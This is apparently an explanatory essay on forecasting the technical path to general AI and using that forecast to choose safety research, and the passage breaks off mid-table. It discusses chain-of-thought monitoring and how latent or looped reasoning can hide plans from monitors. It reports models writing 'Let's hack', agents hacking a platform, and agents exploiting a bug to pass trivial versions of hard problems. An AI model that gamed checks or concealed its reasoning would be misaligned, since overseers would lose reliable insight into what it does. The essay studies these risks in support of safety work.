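# Forecasting the paths and barriers to general AI, and choosing safety research by them

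## Forecasting a path instead of a date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a set of systems acting together, that can do most intellectual work at or above human level. Most forecasts of AGI give a date. They are based on polls of researchers, prediction markets or the growth of computing power, and they contain little information about the system itself. Other forecasts describe how people might build AGI, including the technical steps that would lead to it, the obstacles, and the order in which those obstacles are likely to be overcome.

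For choosing safety research, a forecast of when general AI will arrive is less useful than a forecast of what kind of system it will be. Two forecasters may both say 2035, with one expecting a bigger version of today's chatbots and the other a system that learns from video and plans by internal simulation. They agree on the date but on almost nothing that would help a researcher decide what to study. Two others may differ by fifteen years about the date and still expect the same kind of system, in which case much of the same research is worth doing, though its urgency differs.

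### Terms

A path is a sequence of technical steps by which people might build AGI, including the kind of system that results. A barrier is a missing capability or a resource limit that people would have to overcome on a given path. For example, clumsy robot hands block a path that runs through household work but hardly matter on one that runs through office work done at a screen. A milestone is a barrier restated as an observable achievement. If the barrier is that AI systems keep little of what they learn on the job, a milestone might be an AI that, after six months at one company, does measurably better work there than a fresh copy of itself.

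Surveys often use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that match or beat human workers at their tasks, but its definition varies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, records one version in which machines do most human professions as well as a typical person, and another in which they outperform people at every task. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a 2016 survey whose median respondent put HLMI 45 years away and AI that outperforms humans at all jobs 120 years away, although the two questions were meant to be logically equivalent.

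Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "transformative AI" to such terms because AI could change society enormously without being humanlike or general. Their term suits questions about AI's impact, but it is too broad for questions about how AI might be built, since very different machines could have equally large effects.

### How present systems work

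A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers repeatedly run examples through it, measure the error in the output, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce that error. They don't program the resulting skills by hand, and they can't identify them just by inspecting the parameters. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers.

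A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it, in a long stage called pretraining, to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later stages teach it to follow instructions, reason and act. One such stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic or human judge scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reasoning model is an LLM trained this way to write out its working, called a "chain of thought", before it answers.

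By itself, an LLM only turns text into text. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, notes, plans and repeated turns, so that it can run a program, read the result and try again. Developers call the model and its scaffold together an agent.

Scaling means improving models with more computation, data and parameters while keeping broadly the same methods. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how far the error will fall. Its simplest form is $L = aC^{-b}$, where $L$ is the error in predicting unseen text, $C$ is the computation spent on training, and $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the runs. Each doubling of $C$ multiplies the error by the same factor, $2^{-b}$. If $b = 0.05$, for example, every doubling cuts the error by about 3.4 per cent. Sarma and colleagues note that such laws have held over several orders of magnitude,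 but that it remains unclear how the measured error relates to general intelligence. Much of the disagreement about paths stems from this uncertainty.

### From a path to a research choice

A forecast of the path to general AI can inform the choice of safety research because the path fixes some properties of the eventual system. Those properties determine how the system is likely to fail, and the likely failures determine which research would help.

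Research on reading a model's written reasoning illustrates the steps well. Nearly all of the most capable models use the transformer, a network design in which each token passes upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result computed near the top can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it in again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. People can usually read the chain of thought because pretraining on human writing gives the model a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary senses. When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, there is also no direct pressure on the reasoning to look innocent, and models caught cheating in tests have written "Let's hack" in theirs.

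If AGI is a transformer-based reasoning model, its longer plans, including plans to misbehave, will probably appear in text. It therefore makes sense to build monitors that read the text and to find out when they miss something. After OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what had happened, Tech Brew reported.

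On another path, AIs would do their intermediate reasoning in "latent" states, lists of numbers that pass from step to step without becoming words, as some experimental models already can. The same misbehaviour would then leave little or nothing to read. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), an agenda for building structured arguments that a system is safe to use, is unusually open that its approach depends on the best AIs continuing to resemble LLMs with readable reasoning, unless someone can train a second model to translate their internal states. It also links its assumptions to prediction markets, to track whether others still believe them. If AIs come to reason in latent states, other research becomes more important. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) surveys some of it, including probes that look for signs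 of bad intent directly in the numbers and decoders that turn the states back into text. So far some of those methods recover only part of the computation.

Readability needs more than the right architecture, though. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions. The model must produce a chain of thought and need it for hard problems; people must be able to read it; it must match the computation the model performed; a monitor must catch the harm expressed in it; and reading it must provide information that the model's actions alone do not. Training can break several of these conditions even if the architecture never changes.

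This may already be happening. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning could be monitored, and said the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Davies and Bearman add that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. News reports attributed the change in Astra to a "looped" design, which sends internal results back through the same layers before producing a token. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this, and Tech Brew described the reported use of looping as limited. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often, but that this was not intentional.

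*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) treats looping and greater capability as separate possible explanations for reduced monitorability. It cites evidence that more capable models are less monitorable anyway, and sets out to test the effect of looping. If looping is the cause, a developer who values readable reasoning can decline to use it. If capability is the cause, monitorability declines even on the most conventional path, and a research programme that relied on it will be useful only for a limited time, even though it forecast the path correctly.

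One latent-reasoning model, however, appears to be about as easy to monitor as an ordinary one. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it over many steps, passing along vectors that people can't read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured its "opaque serial depth", the longest run of computation that passes through nothing a person can interpret. With the vectors counted as opaque, this depth was 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model. The researchers then replaced each vector with a handful of the likeliest tokens. Performance held up, and the tokens were mostly guesses at the final words or their neighbours. Counting these tokens as readable lowered the ratio to 1.1. The two models also had similar results on standard monitoring tests. Engels and colleagues warn that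 these findings depend on particular design choices and may not apply to later latent-reasoning models.

To settle this research question, a forecaster needs to predict whether hard reasoning will still have to pass through something people can read. Describing a path as "an LLM" or "not an LLM" is too coarse for that. The DiffusionGemma study describes pressure in both directions. It says that text leaves out much of the information inside a network, which is a reason to abandon it, but that pretraining makes language such an effective medium for reasoning that moving away from it would probably take a lot of further training.

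Developers also choose paths, at least in part. Korbak and colleagues urged them to weigh readability when choosing a new architecture, and OpenAI calls preserving it a core goal of its research programme. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) goes further and proposes confining dangerous capabilities and risky strategic reasoning to separate compartments of the network, so that using them produces a signal that is hard to hide. A path forecast can therefore support preparing for the system that seems likely, or working to make a safer one more likely.

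### From the 2012 roadmap to RAND's archetypes

Attempts to map the way to AGI are older than LLMs. In the 2000s a small group of researchers wanted to return to general intelligence while most of the field worked on specific tasks. They started their own conferences in 2008 and a journal in 2009, according to Temple University's introductory web page *Artificial General Intelligence*. In October 2009 some of them met in Knoxville, Tennessee, to draw a roadmap, which Adams, Arel and colleagues published as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012).

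A technology roadmap normally follows a single line of milestones from a known starting point to an agreed goal, but they had no known starting point or agreed goal. They chose the goal of automating most of the tasks that people do for pay. They then drew on child psychology to map a landscape, with stages of individual mental development on one axis and growing engagement with society and culture on the other, and placed seven scenarios on it as milestones. In one, a system learns unfamiliar video games using only the picture, the sound and the controller. In another, it works through the grade-school reading curriculum. The best known is the Wozniak test, named after the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters a house it has never seen, finds the kitchen and makes a cup of coffee.

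Adams and colleagues refused to put the abilities in order. They observed that deep-learning researchers tended to start with perception and movement, while researchers working with formal logic tended to start with language and inference, so any fixed order would have favoured one group's research programme. That caution now looks wise, since the deep-learning systems that came to dominate the field started from text. But without an order, readers cannot use the roadmap to predict which milestone will come next, or to tell which one would mean that several others are close. Two years later Goertzel (2014), one of the roadmap's co-authors, still judged measures of partial progress controversial. The AGI designs he described ranged from symbolic systems to ones in which intelligence was supposed to emerge from simpler parts.

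By 2018 surveys had started to distinguish between kinds of system. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences about two routes to the same level of automation: many narrow systems that collectively cover human tasks, and one broadly capable system that does them all. For 90 per cent of paid tasks, the median answer was 25 years by the first route and 32.5 by the second. For 99 per cent, both medians were 50 years. With only 164 completed responses, the survey is weak evidence about the future, but it shows that experts gave different answers when asked about different kinds of system.

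RAND's 2026 review sorts the current debate into three archetypes. It synthesizes public literature but is not a systematic review, and language models drafted most of its prose under the researchers' direction. Its categories are useful for describing the range of opinion, but they don't establish who is right.

Scaling maximalists expect more computation, incremental improvements and AI help with research to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm-shift advocates think that deep learning is a sound foundation but that scaling it will not be enough. Some of them expect targeted additions to lead to AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Others expect it to take a more radical departure, perhaps in the 2050s or later. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known paradigm-shift advocates, argues that LLMs lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the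 senses and the capacity to plan. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence for deciding between these camps would come from training runs costing $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle new kinds of problem, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps.

Economic skeptics, the remaining archetype, doubt that AGI-level ability would transform the economy quickly, given regulation, liability, the need for robots and factories, and the time that organisations take to change. Productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Someone can consistently expect AGI in 2030 and no major effect on jobs until 2045. An economic skeptic can also agree with LeCun about architecture, or with the scaling maximalists, because slow adoption implies almost nothing about how the system is designed. Slow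 adoption does affect how long society has to respond once a system exists. It may also affect the path indirectly, since sales help to pay for the next round of computation.

That leaves RAND with two technical camps, which is enough for its advice on how urgently to prepare but not for choosing research. "Scaling will not be enough" covers both an LLM with a better memory and a machine that learns in some different way, and the two would fail differently. Dividing forecasts by the system they lead to gives five views. The first holds that present methods are enough if they are scaled up and steadily refined. The second keeps language models as the core but holds that they need added memory and the ability to manage their own work. The third expects general ability to come from many systems working together, none of them general on its own. The fourth expects a different kind of learning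 system. The fifth is about who will remove the remaining barriers, and it expects AI itself to do that research, whatever the barriers turn out to be.

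## How experts are asked to name barriers and put them in order

The 2012 roadmap left its milestones unordered because any fixed order would have favoured one research programme over others. Later researchers tried to get an order from experts instead of imposing one. They collected barriers from people who study machines or minds, then asked which barriers must be overcome before others.

### Cremer's interviews

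Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020 about the limits of deep learning, and published the results in 2021. She was dissatisfied with surveys like the 2016 one with the 45-year median, which asked 352 machine-learning researchers for probabilities. Some were highly confident of HLMI within a decade, while others gave it a 10 per cent chance by the end of the century. The median doesn't show this split, and the probabilities alone don't show who has the better reasons. Cremer therefore asked her experts for reasons rather than dates.

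Cremer chose her interviewees to get a variety of arguments. She divided the candidates by discipline, rank and sector, then looked within each group for people whose talks, articles or employer connected them with the question. She preferred people who already knew the idea of HLMI. Her sample consisted of eight machine learning researchers, seven researchers in other parts of computer science, three philosophers, one engineer, and two people each from cognitive psychology, mathematics and computational neuroscience. Seven were professors and three were doctoral students. Most lived near London, Oxford, Cambridge or San Francisco, and 23 of the 25 were white men. This sample can't show how common a view is, and it may miss barriers that only people outside this group would think of.

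The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that the interviewer prepares questions but can also follow up on the answers. Each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Everyone used the same definition of HLMI, a system or collection of systems that performs like an average adult on tests of the cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant work. Cremer adapted the questions to each person's field, so she didn't ask philosophers about technical attacks on neural networks or machine-learning researchers about child development. Her questions included what deep learning would never be able to do and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper.

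Cremer listed every limitation that anyone named in the transcripts, keeping the speaker's own terms, and ended up with 40. She also sorted the arguments into optimistic and pessimistic ones, and counted an issue as an origin of the disagreement only if both sides used it. For example, abstraction counted if one expert said that neural networks have great potential because they form abstractions, and another said that they are limited because they don't. Cremer did all the interviewing, note-taking and coding herself, so there was no check on whether a second reader would have sorted the arguments the same way.

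The two camps differed most on whether scale could replace new ideas. Optimists thought that researchers might already have found the core components of intelligence, and that trial and error with more data and computation could be enough from there. One said that existing techniques would certainly work given "evolutionary amounts of compute". Pessimists expected to need new ideas, and one described the belief that progress would simply continue as "more of a form of religion". They also complained of poor benchmarks and unpublished negative results, and doubted that trial and error could reach a goal as ill-defined as HLMI.

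Beneath this general difference Cremer found five specific ones.

- **Abstraction.** Optimists credited the success of neural networks to their finding useful representations without being given human preconceptions. Pessimists thought the networks still lacked abstract, "disentangled" representations, in which, say, the shape and colour of an object are separate and can be recombined.
- **Generalisation.** Optimists were impressed by how well trained networks handled test data they had not seen. Pessimists listed generalising among the missing skills, and said that each new feature cost a disproportionate amount of extra data. Both observations can be correct, since a network may do well on fresh examples of a familiar task and badly on an unfamiliar one.
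- **Explanatory models.** Experts disagreed about whether a system needs a compact model of what causes what, and whether deep learning could feasibly build one. When pessimists said that an insight was missing, optimists tended to reply either that deep learning would get there or that intelligence didn't require it.
- **Emergence of planning.** Optimists thought that long-term, hierarchical planning might appear by itself if the training environment was complex enough. Pessimists rarely believed that more data and computation alone would produce new skills, and considered that route infeasible or inefficient.
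- **Intervention.** The dispute here was whether a system has to learn by acting in a complex, real environment, and whether deep learning can support that. The pessimistic case needs a yes to the need and a no to the ability. An optimist can deny either half, though someone who accepts the need should still expect slower progress, because real-world trials take real time.

These differences are more useful for planning research than a spread of dates, because an experiment could narrow each of them. Cremer suggested that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and that optimists then try to solve those tasks with deep learning.

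### From a list to a graph

A list of 40 limitations doesn't show which matter most. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) used the interviews to demonstrate a way to find out. They looked for milestones that unlock many others and so give early warning, which they called canaries after the birds that warned miners of bad air. An earlier version, *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), presented the method as an aid to both governance and research prioritisation. The 2021 paper is mostly about governance and public participation.

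Users of the method first choose an event they want warning of, which can be as broad as HLMI or as narrow as effective voter manipulation by chatbots. The method then has three steps.

1. **Elicit milestones.** The organisers ask experts about things they know from their daily work. Machine-learning researchers describe the limits of the methods they use, and psychologists describe human capacities they don't see in machines. The organisers then restate each limitation as an ability. Interviews can supply the first list, and a survey of a larger group can check it.
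2. **Draw a dependency graph.** Experts connect the milestones with arrows. Each can draw a graph alone and then merge it with the others in a chaired discussion, or the whole group can argue over a single graph and vote where it can't agree.
3. **Pick out the canaries.** These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks, meaning milestones that block the only way to something important.

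Restating limitations as milestones is harder than it sounds. Cremer and Whittlestone's appendix turns the interviewees' limitations into 34 abilities, and some are poor milestones. For example, there is no agreed way to tell when a machine has conscious perception, "the ability to experience the world from a first-person perspective". Two other entries, interpretability and metric identification, are safety problems as much as capabilities. Interpretability is people's ability to understand what happens inside a network. Metric identification is the ability to choose a measure of success such that maximising it accomplishes the task as intended. On a map that includes these entries, some safety research is also work on removing barriers to HLMI.

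An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B. Experts can agree on a stricter meaning, that B is impossible without A. A bottleneck is a real obstacle only under the stricter meaning. If A merely helps, researchers may reach B by another route, and the canary will give no warning.

For their HLMI example, Cremer and Whittlestone drew an illustrative graph with nearly thirty milestones. The 25 interviewees had supplied the limitations, but the two drew all the arrows themselves. They explain only a small part of the graph in words.

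| Milestone | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| Variable-binding representations | Grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation, flexible memory |
| Flexible memory | Learning from changing data, continual learning, reinterpreting old data |
| Concept formation | Positing unobservables |
| Positing unobservables | Causal reasoning |

Variable binding means attaching a symbol to something a system has learned so that the system can reuse what it learned elsewhere. Someone who understands "X lent Y a book" can substitute any two people for X and Y. Flexible memory means storing knowledge in a form that a system can retrieve and update in new situations. Positing unobservables means reasoning about things not visible in a scene, such as how many objects it contains or what a person intends.

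Variable binding has four direct arrows in this table. One leads to flexible memory, which has three arrows of its own, so seven milestones are downstream of variable binding. In their appendix, Cremer and Whittlestone add two more arrows from flexible memory, which bring the total to nine. These lead to analogical reasoning and to coping with "brittle" environments, where rewards are unclear or come late. The chain from concept formation through unobservables to causal reasoning brings the total to eleven.

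Counting direct arrows can rank milestones differently from counting everything downstream. The text and appendix name five direct arrows from flexible memory and four from variable binding, but everything that flexible memory leads to is also downstream of variable binding. Variable binding would give an earlier but less specific warning than flexible memory. Cremer and Whittlestone named both as candidate canaries, along with positing unobservables.

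The result also depends heavily on the arrow from variable binding to flexible memory. Without it, the number of milestones downstream of variable binding falls from eleven to five. The argument for the arrow is that a system can't store rich sensory input efficiently without first compressing it into abstract representations. That is plausible for a memory inside the network, but a scaffold that saves notes as text and searches them later also provides a kind of memory, and it needs no new advance in variable binding. The dependency therefore holds for some designs and not others, so anyone who draws the arrow is already assuming something about the path to general AI.

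Cremer and Whittlestone would partly accept this. They expected a graph for something as vague as HLMI to be less reliable than one for a narrow application, and wanted experts to mark their uncertainty on it. They also favoured a low threshold for calling something a canary, since watching a few false ones does less harm than missing a real one. They defended the method by arguing that researchers already rely on private maps whenever they choose a project, and that a shared map at least opens the assumptions to criticism. They admitted that a shared map might also help people remove the barriers faster. A canary is useful only if there is a delay before the later milestones are reached, but the arrows show only their order, and Cremer and Whittlestone left time estimates to future work.

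### A Delphi study of what forecasters should study

When experts meet to agree on a graph, they defer to whoever is senior or confident. The Delphi technique, which RAND developed, is meant to avoid this. Experts answer questions separately, a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary, and they answer again after reading it, sometimes over several rounds. Ross Gruetzemacher had earlier proposed combining Delphi with maps of how milestones relate to one another, and Cremer and Whittlestone endorsed the idea.

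Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used the technique for a different purpose. They asked what people who forecast AI should work on. They invited 32 experts, mainly from economics, technological forecasting and AI forecasting, and 15 took part. In the opening round the experts wrote free answers to four questions:

- whether AI forecasting is, or could be, a well-defined research topic;
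- which questions it should prioritise;
- which methods it should use;
- which important topics people were neglecting.

The facilitators merged duplicate answers, grouped the rest by theme and sent back a summary for comment. Twelve of the 15 participants then rated each question and method from 1 to 5, once for importance and once for feasibility.

On average, the panel rated the research questions 3.83 for importance and 3.35 for feasibility. High priorities included how to check forecasts that have only partly come due, how good various measures of AI performance are, and how to make forecasts "action-guiding". The panel thought statistical methods were more promising than expert judgement, but saw considerable value in using judgement to supplement them.

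With twelve raters, small differences between scores mean little. The experts also scored the items only once, so they could not revise their ratings after seeing the others', which is how a Delphi study might be expected to improve on a survey. The study's list of priorities is still informative because it points to a gap in the canary method. Cremer and Whittlestone gave a procedure for producing a map, but said its accuracy could be studied only by trying it and tracking its predictions. The Delphi panel, made up largely of people who forecast or study forecasting, also put checking forecasts near the top of its list, along with finding out how to make them useful for decisions.

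### Google DeepMind's map from AGI to superintelligence

AI laboratories also make their own forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind think AI could develop beyond AGI. The paper has fourteen authors, including Shane Legg, one of the company's founders. They argue from published research and theory rather than interviews or a panel, and they weigh the arguments themselves where Cremer recorded a disagreement without taking a side.

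Their map starts once AGI has been reached, by which they mean a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It ends at artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The paper therefore does not directly forecast how people will build AGI, but several of its barriers would also stand in the way before AGI. It also reports fairly broad agreement that the current recipe of pretraining, fine-tuning and reasoning at the time of use will not reach AGI on its own. The missing ingredients it describes include much longer context, continual learning and robust decisions in interactive environments.

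Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, which could run in parallel and speed one another up.

**Scaling** continues what has worked so far. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for more efficient algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Ten years at that rate would give a factor of ten billion. But more computation doesn't automatically mean more intelligence. They point out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress comes from searching more cleverly. Their stronger argument for scaling is that even if each AGI stayed at human level, millions or billions of fast copies could together amount to a superintelligence.

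**Paradigm shifts** would replace the current approach with new architectures or training procedures. Genewein and colleagues distinguish them from "evolutions", such as adding continual learning to existing models, which many researchers are already pursuing. They consider paradigm shifts nearly impossible to predict, and recommend theory that would hold for any architecture.

**Group agents** are collectives of AGIs, such as a fully automated company, that solve problems no single member could. They could communicate much faster than people and might need fewer layers of management. Human groups benefit from working in parallel and from having members who differ. It is an open question whether many copies of one model would get the benefit of differing members.

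**Recursive improvement** means AI systems helping to produce better AI systems. The paper describes three mechanisms and compares them with human evolution. AIs can improve their own code and hardware designs, as genes change a species. They can produce proofs, tools and data that later systems learn from, as people inherit a culture. They can also divide labour and reinvest the resources this frees. Genewein and colleagues think weak forms of recursive improvement are already happening, but say the full form could accelerate explosively or soon fizzle out.

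The paper sets seven barriers against these pathways and names the forces that might overcome each one. It first appeared in June, but the version that lists all seven barriers cites work from as late as November 2026.

The *data wall* is the shortage of good new data for training larger models. Models have been growing faster than the supply of new human text, which by one estimate will run out this decade. Training a model naively on its own output can make it worse. But a model can use extra computation to improve its answers and then learn from the improved versions, which is roughly how DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go. Simulations can also provide more training data. Genewein and colleagues conclude that data may slow scaling without stopping it.

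*Economic and natural resources* may not keep pace either. Scaling needs money, chips, energy and sites for data centres, and moving data between thousands of chips can waste much of the computation. The paper argues that these limits could be a major bottleneck if progress comes only from scaling, but may hardly matter if it comes mostly from better algorithms.

The *neural paradigm* itself may be insufficient. Flaws that may be permanent include invented facts, vulnerability to instructions hidden in the text a model reads, and poor handling of uncertainty. A less familiar flaw is that a model trained on records of people's actions may copy the actions without learning when they make sense, because the records can leave out what those people knew. Genewein and colleagues observe that all of these problems have eased somewhat with newer models, but that it is unclear whether this will continue.

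*Research gets harder* as a field matures. The paper cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. AI could offset this. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after $\log_{10} 18 \approx 1.26$ years. The paper says this would cost the same, but concedes that part of the growth is new spending on hardware. Without that spending, effective compute grows by a factor of $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ a year and the wait is $\log 18 / \log 4.5 \approx 1.9$ years, which is still short. A greater weakness in the argument is that more researchers don't make experiments run faster, which the paper also acknowledges.

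The *abstraction barrier* is the most speculative of the seven. Co-author Alexander Lerchner hypothesizes that systems trained on human concepts can recombine them but can't form fundamentally new ones. The paper judges it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on the same amount of text but only on science from before Newton. That judgment is an intuition, since the paper doesn't run the experiment, and Lerchner's underlying argument that new concepts require an agent with experiences is contested in philosophy of mind. A more modest version of the hypothesis doesn't depend on that argument. New concepts about the physical world have to be tested against it, and experiments on chemical reactions and living organisms can't go faster than the processes they study. That would limit the speed of recursive improvement even if AIs were good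 at inventing concepts. The need for physical testing also brings back the dispute about intervention from Cremer's interviews.

The *evaluation problem* is that developers need a fast, reliable signal of whether a system has improved, but have no general way to get one for superhuman abilities. Strong optimisation exploits the flaws in whatever automatic measure they use. Genewein and colleagues cite recent incidents in which groups of agents exploited such flaws, and a case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others did the same. But some agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AIs as monitors, provided they can resist collusion and persuasion.

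The remaining barrier is *deliberate slowdown*, through regulation or a public reaction to accidents, job losses or misuse. Economic and military competition would work against a slowdown, and according to the paper, effective international coordination may be unrealistic.

Pairing barriers with counterforces is a fair way to lay out an argument, but it makes the map hard to refute. The map describes almost every barrier as possibly serious and possibly minor, and gives no probabilities or date by which a reader could tell which. Genewein and colleagues present the size of each barrier as an open research question and don't rank them.

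Their reasoning still implies a partial order. They identify evaluation as one of the most plausible obstacles to recursive improvement. Automated research is their main answer to research getting harder, and it could also help find a successor to the neural paradigm. Better evaluation is therefore a candidate canary by Cremer and Whittlestone's rule. It is a better candidate than most of the 34 abilities, because developers would notice fairly quickly if their measures of progress stopped working.

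The paper's research agenda is mostly measurement and forecasting, but parts of it connect a pathway to a safety problem. For group agents, it includes studying how people could steer a very large collective and stop falsehoods from spreading through it. For recursive improvement, it recommends tracking how much AI research AIs are doing and how involved humans still are. For evaluation, the paper describes keeping systems safe and aligned as they pass human level as an unsolved problem, whichever approach to measurement developers choose.

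## The view that present methods are enough

This view requires the fewest inventions of the five. Its holders expect general AI to develop directly from today's language models through more computation, better data, more reinforcement learning and many small refinements. They don't expect to need a new theory of intelligence.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, states the premise clearly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks the techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing the intelligence coming from a much simpler and less interpretable process", namely training a predictor on a very large body of data, though he grants that from afar the field looks like a diverse set of techniques for particular abilities.

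The argument for reaching AGI this way is that a model predicts the next line of a proof or program better if it has the understanding that produced that line. Training therefore rewards every ability that leaves a trace in the data. On this account, most of the 40 limitations that Cremer's interviewees named exist because the predictor isn't good enough yet, or because developers haven't finished drawing out what it has learned, so each one doesn't need its own discovery. History gives the argument some support, since general learning methods with plenty of computation have repeatedly beaten programs that relied on a human theory of how to think.

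Even if Pachocki is right about the source of past progress, the same source may not be enough for AGI. To argue that it will be, people who hold this view measure how performance has improved, fit a curve, and extend it.

### What a scaling law predicts

Pachocki treats a predictor and a compressor as equivalent. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, an ideal code can store that token in $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token given a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one given 1/1,024 takes ten. The average number of bits per token over a text is the model's loss, the error that scaling laws describe. Perplexity expresses the same quantity differently. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

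The simple scaling law $L = aC^{-b}$ is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so developers can train several small models, fit the line, and predict the loss of a model too expensive to train twice. A more careful version is $L = E + aC^{-b}$, where $E$ is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. With $b = 0.05$, each halving of the removable part takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computation. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, each halving would take about six years.

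Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss "an excellent research tool". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Sarma and colleagues also count scaling laws among the forecasting inputs with predictive value, though no theory guarantees that they will keep holding.

Progress can be uneven over time. In November 2026 Pachocki released the loss of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight segments to this data. In this fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

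Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the data as evidence that pretraining is still progressing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the curve is nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training stages and the move to reasoning models. Some of the curve's shape may be an artifact, as the researcher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small, and it changed how its models divide text into tokens partway through the series.

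If the curve is roughly right, someone who watched only pretraining loss in 2025 would have missed most of the progress of the previous two years and predicted too little progress for 2026.

### METR's time horizon

It is hard to tell from a model's loss what work it can do, and nobody can use a scaling law to predict when a model will be able to run a research project. The evaluation nonprofit METR uses a more interpretable measure, the time horizon, which measures an AI's abilities in hours of human labour.

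*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

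The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. For 21 tasks they had to rely on estimates. AI agents then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted this curve:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

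Here $p$ is the agent's chance of success, $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. An agent with a five-hour horizon usually finishes a five-hour task much sooner than a person would.

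The same curve also gives the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Since $\sigma(x) = 0.8$ when $x = \ln 4$, this length is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$, using natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, so a model that succeeds half the time on tasks the length of a working day may reach 80 per cent only on tasks of an hour or two.

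When they plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release dates, the points lay close to a straight line, from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The horizon had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. As a forecast, the line is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

where $H_0$ is today's horizon, $t$ the time from now, and $d$ the doubling time. To go from five hours to 40, a working week, the horizon has to grow eightfold. That is three doublings, which take 21 months if $d$ is seven months and 12 if it is four.

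| Horizon, starting from 5 hours | Doublings | At 7 months each | At 4 months each |
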